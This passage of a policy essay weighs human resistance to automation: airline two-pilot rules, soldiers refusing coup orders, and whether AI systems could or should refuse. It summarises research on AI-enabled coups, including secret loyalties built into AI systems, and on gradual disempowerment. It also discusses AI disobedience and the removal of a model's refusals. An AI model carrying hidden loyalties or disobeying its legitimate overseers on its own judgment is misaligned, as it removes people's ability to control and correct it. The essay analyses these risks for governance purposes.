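| Notices that a colleague has fallen ill | A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average; the sensors available are slower and less accurate |
| Catches mistakes | One lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the other pilot came back |
| Takes over in an emergency | Someone who has just woken can be groggy for up to 35 minutes, though the simulator experiment found no effect on performance |
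| Covers for breaks | Healthy pilots need the toilet a little less often than every two hours, and the trial shifts lasted two and a half |

The researchers concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the idea is unsafe. They couldn't estimate how well some of the planned systems for supporting a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had given no details of them. The sleep experiment's reassuring result is weak evidence too, because few pilots took part. But the manufacturers want the change, so they should have to produce the evidence. Until they do, the pilots' objection is justified caution, even if some of them are mainly worried about their jobs.

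Other parts of the pilots' position look more like occupational resistance. Rutten and colleagues expect pilots to reject intrusive monitoring, although a lone pilot who fell ill would need some such equipment to raise the alarm. The pilots' associations hold that technology must complement the two-person crew and never replace it, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. If they mean this literally, no test result could change their view. ALPA does campaign for new technology, such as a display that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. It says the display would supplement pilots' judgement, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for ADS-B In Mandate at Annual Safety Forum*. This campaign is weak evidence of ALPA's motives, because a union that cared only about safety would want such a display and one that cared only about jobs might too.

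Pilots also have reason to distrust monitoring by their employers. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that only 11.9 percent of 7,200 surveyed pilots trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue. More than three-quarters said they had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. That figure may be too high, because a pilots' association published the survey and tired pilots had the most reason to answer it. Even a much lower share would matter, because if a pilot flying alone fell asleep, nobody in the cockpit would be awake.

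Research wasn't the only influence on EASA. The agency became more cautious in January 2025, five months before the final report, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*. Patrick Ky, who ran the agency for ten years and openly supported single-pilot flying, had left by then. The new leaders may have been more sceptical, or they may have known what the researchers were finding.

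European rules still require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet. EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology for crews of two, and will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves useful in two-pilot cockpits. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes the agency's view that single-pilot flights are "not foreseeable in the next decade". Meanwhile, American and European regulators agreed in June to speed up the introduction of more cockpit automation, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). EASA is also working towards specific requirements for AI, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). ALPA, which has more than 80,000 members, will continue to oppose single-pilot airliners (AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*).

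The second airline pilot's job therefore looks secure into the 2030s, largely because the regulator requires two pilots at every airline, so none can save money by flying with one. Armed forces have no regulator above their governments, and AI companies face few outside rules about who must approve their work. In a peacetime air force, resistance could still delay a handover to autonomous systems by a decade, but a long war would probably shorten that delay. Resistance will probably delay the handover least at AI companies.

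### The argument from refusal

One argument that people should resist applies even if machines do the work well. People who have to carry out an order can refuse it if it is unlawful, and a ruler who needs people has to pay some attention to what they want. Replacing them with machines removes both restraints. On this view, a pilot who resists automation for selfish reasons may still be protecting everyone else.

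*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about sudden seizures of power. Plotters have always needed soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep the state running, and any of these people might refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems can do their work, plotters no longer need to ask them. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

- A leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him.
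- Someone secretly builds loyalty to themselves into systems that others come to rely on.
- A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning a coup.

In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson begins by describing how people stage coups without AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same danger inside AI companies, where a small group could use a powerful internal system to do what once took many conspirators.

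Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could drift away from what their citizens want without anyone plotting it. In their view, governments serve their citizens fairly well partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil depend on their citizens less and can listen to them less. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, so it can't mistreat those people, or the communities they come from, too badly. If machines did this work and also produced most of the tax revenue, a government could respond less to what its citizens want, even if it still held elections.

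The two papers call for different kinds of resistance. A few people in the right posts might stop a coup, but keeping a government dependent on its citizens takes millions of people. Giving one officer a veto over each drone does almost nothing to preserve that dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* also values human involvement highly but expects competition to remove it, which is discouraging for anyone counting on resistance.

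### What people have done with the power to refuse

In August 1991 hardliners seized power in Moscow and wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The army jailed and replaced him, and the 38th took part in the killing that June.

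Often almost nobody refuses. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen whose commander told them in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted, and the battalion killed some 1,500 people that day. Others avoided shooting once it had begun, but Browning estimates they were no more than a fifth of the men assigned to it.

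Soldiers who are free to disobey a tyrant can also overthrow an elected government. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. In Chile, plotters killed the army's commander, René Schneider, in 1970 because he insisted that soldiers stay out of politics. His successor, Carlos Prats, took the same view and resigned in August 1973 after losing his generals' support. Augusto Pinochet replaced him and seized power less than three weeks later. Chile's soldiers could still refuse orders, but this did not protect the government once the plotters had removed the few officers who would have led a refusal.

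AI company staff have also used their leverage against a check on management. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff may have been right about him, but the board existed to restrain management, and it lost because the company needed its employees more than its board. Many of those employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because they had shares to sell.

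This record supports a modest version of the argument, which is that needing many people makes an unlawful order riskier to give, without making it likely to fail. A whole unit's refusal stopped the order in Moscow, but superiors could replace one general, and a commander could manage without a dozen policemen. The record probably understates the effect of refusal, because a leader who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order.

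### Could the machine refuse?

A machine could also refuse orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that developers can design AI systems to turn down some commands, even though nobody can hold the systems morally accountable. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should be able to disobey when obedience would be unsafe or counterproductive. Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. A weapon that reliably refused unlawful orders would have behaved better than most of the policemen at Józefów, who took part in the shooting.

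One difficulty is that copies of a model tend to make the same choice. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 soldiers, each with an independent 3 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 obey is only about 5 percent. If 100 copies of a model that refuses 3 percent of such orders do the work instead, and they all make the same choice, the chance is 97 percent. The gap is smaller in practice because real soldiers influence one another. The model could also be much more scrupulous than a soldier, but if its developers have made a mistake, every copy has it.

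Whoever controls the software can remove its ability to refuse, and may well want to. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments would find AI officials attractive partly because AI doesn't challenge authority out of personal conviction, and the Pentagon already complains that Claude might refuse to act. A machine's refusal therefore depends on people who are able and willing to block changes to its instructions.

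### What resistance costs

Refusing to delegate control to an autonomous system can kill people. The US Air Force had flown a working version of automatic ground collision avoidance by the late 1990s, but it didn't start fitting the system to its F-16s until 2014, and some pilots flew into the ground in the meantime. The system has since saved more than ten pilots. Money and the risk of false alarms explain part of the delay, and pilots' dislike of a computer taking the controls probably explains some of it too.

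Resistance also protects privilege. The bomber pilots who kept money from missile programs weren't defending anyone's right to refuse an order. Some people also do badly the job they are protecting, such as pilots who fly while tired or an officer who approves targets too fast to read them. An officer who approves everything isn't likely to refuse an unlawful order either, so keeping that officer reduces accuracy without adding a safeguard.

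### A safer weapon that nobody can refuse to use

Suppose an air force's crews kill 40 civilians a year by mistake, and years of testing prove that autonomous aircraft would kill 20. Replacing the crews would also remove the last people who could refuse an order to bomb their own capital. Should the air force make the change?

Suppose also that such an order would kill 10,000 people, and that the crews' refusal would prevent the attack one time in five. Keeping the crews then saves an average of 2,000 lives each time a government gives the order, while replacing them saves 20 lives every year. Both choices save the same number of lives if the order comes once a century, so a country should keep the crews if the order is likelier than that and replace them otherwise. One in five may be too high, since Chilean pilots bombed the presidential palace in Santiago in 1973.

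The sum leaves out the risk of a government that no longer needs anyone's obedience, which might last for generations and would have far more victims than one attack. But if people can put any number they like on a remote catastrophe, they can use it to justify keeping every existing job. Anyone who argues for keeping crews on these grounds should have to explain which order the crews would refuse and why their superiors couldn't replace them. Most of the protection is already gone once only one person is left who could refuse.

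The tests behind the phrase "proven safer" measure only how accurately the aircraft carries out lawful missions. They can't show who will give it orders in twenty years, and a more accurate aircraft would also carry out an unlawful order more accurately. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that if a weapon is too dangerous to allow disobedience, people should question whether to build it. That may be right for some weapons, but not building this aircraft would give up the 20 lives a year it would save, and it would leave open whether someone other than the crew could refuse unlawful orders.

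### Keeping the check without keeping the job

The air force faces that dilemma only because the power to refuse comes with the crew's job. A rule that specifies which occupation must do the work, or how many people must do it, protects jobs. A check on the work can be protected separately, by giving someone independent the power to stop it, along with the time and information to use that power.

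Europe's two-pilot rule protects both the check that a second pilot provides and the second pilot's job. A rule that protected only the check would require an airliner to have a person or system that notices a pilot's collapse within about 90 seconds and catches mistakes at least as well as a colleague does. Pilots could then object that a system had failed the standard, but not merely that it wasn't a pilot.

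People who act as a check still need some job security. TimesLIVE's *Pilot union plans to call on European regulators to close labour loophole* (2026) cites a survey of more than 4,000 pilots, nearly 14 percent of whom were not employed directly by their airline. Those pilots reported more job insecurity and were more reluctant to report fatigue. In the larger 2026 survey, 69.1 percent of pilots worried about what would happen if they refused to extend a shift. Someone who can be dismissed at a day's notice will find it hard to refuse. To act as a check, they need protection from dismissal for refusing, but not the much broader protection from ever becoming unnecessary.

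An armed force could let machines fly, navigate and aim as well as they are able, under a rule like this:

- Armed autonomous systems may not operate on home territory unless two officials agree who do not answer to the same superior.
- Either official can refuse, and only a court can remove them for it.
- Both must also agree to any change in what the machines will refuse to do.
- Inspectors put unlawful orders into exercises without warning, and publish how often the officials and the machines refused.

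This rule does not require a cockpit, a pilot's badge or a particular number of crew. Pilots would probably argue that only a pilot can judge such orders. The exercises would show whether pilots refuse unlawful orders more often than lawyers or engineers do.

An AI company could apply the same idea to its own models. Changing whom a model obeys would require agreement from people in separate departments, and outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. Agents could still write all the code. The people with the power to refuse a change would need to understand it, but they wouldn't have to be the developers who used to write the code.

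Rules like these could make a coup harder, but they would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because giving a few hundred officials vetoes doesn't make a government depend on its citizens. Keeping a few thousand pilots in cockpits wouldn't be enough to prevent it either. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.
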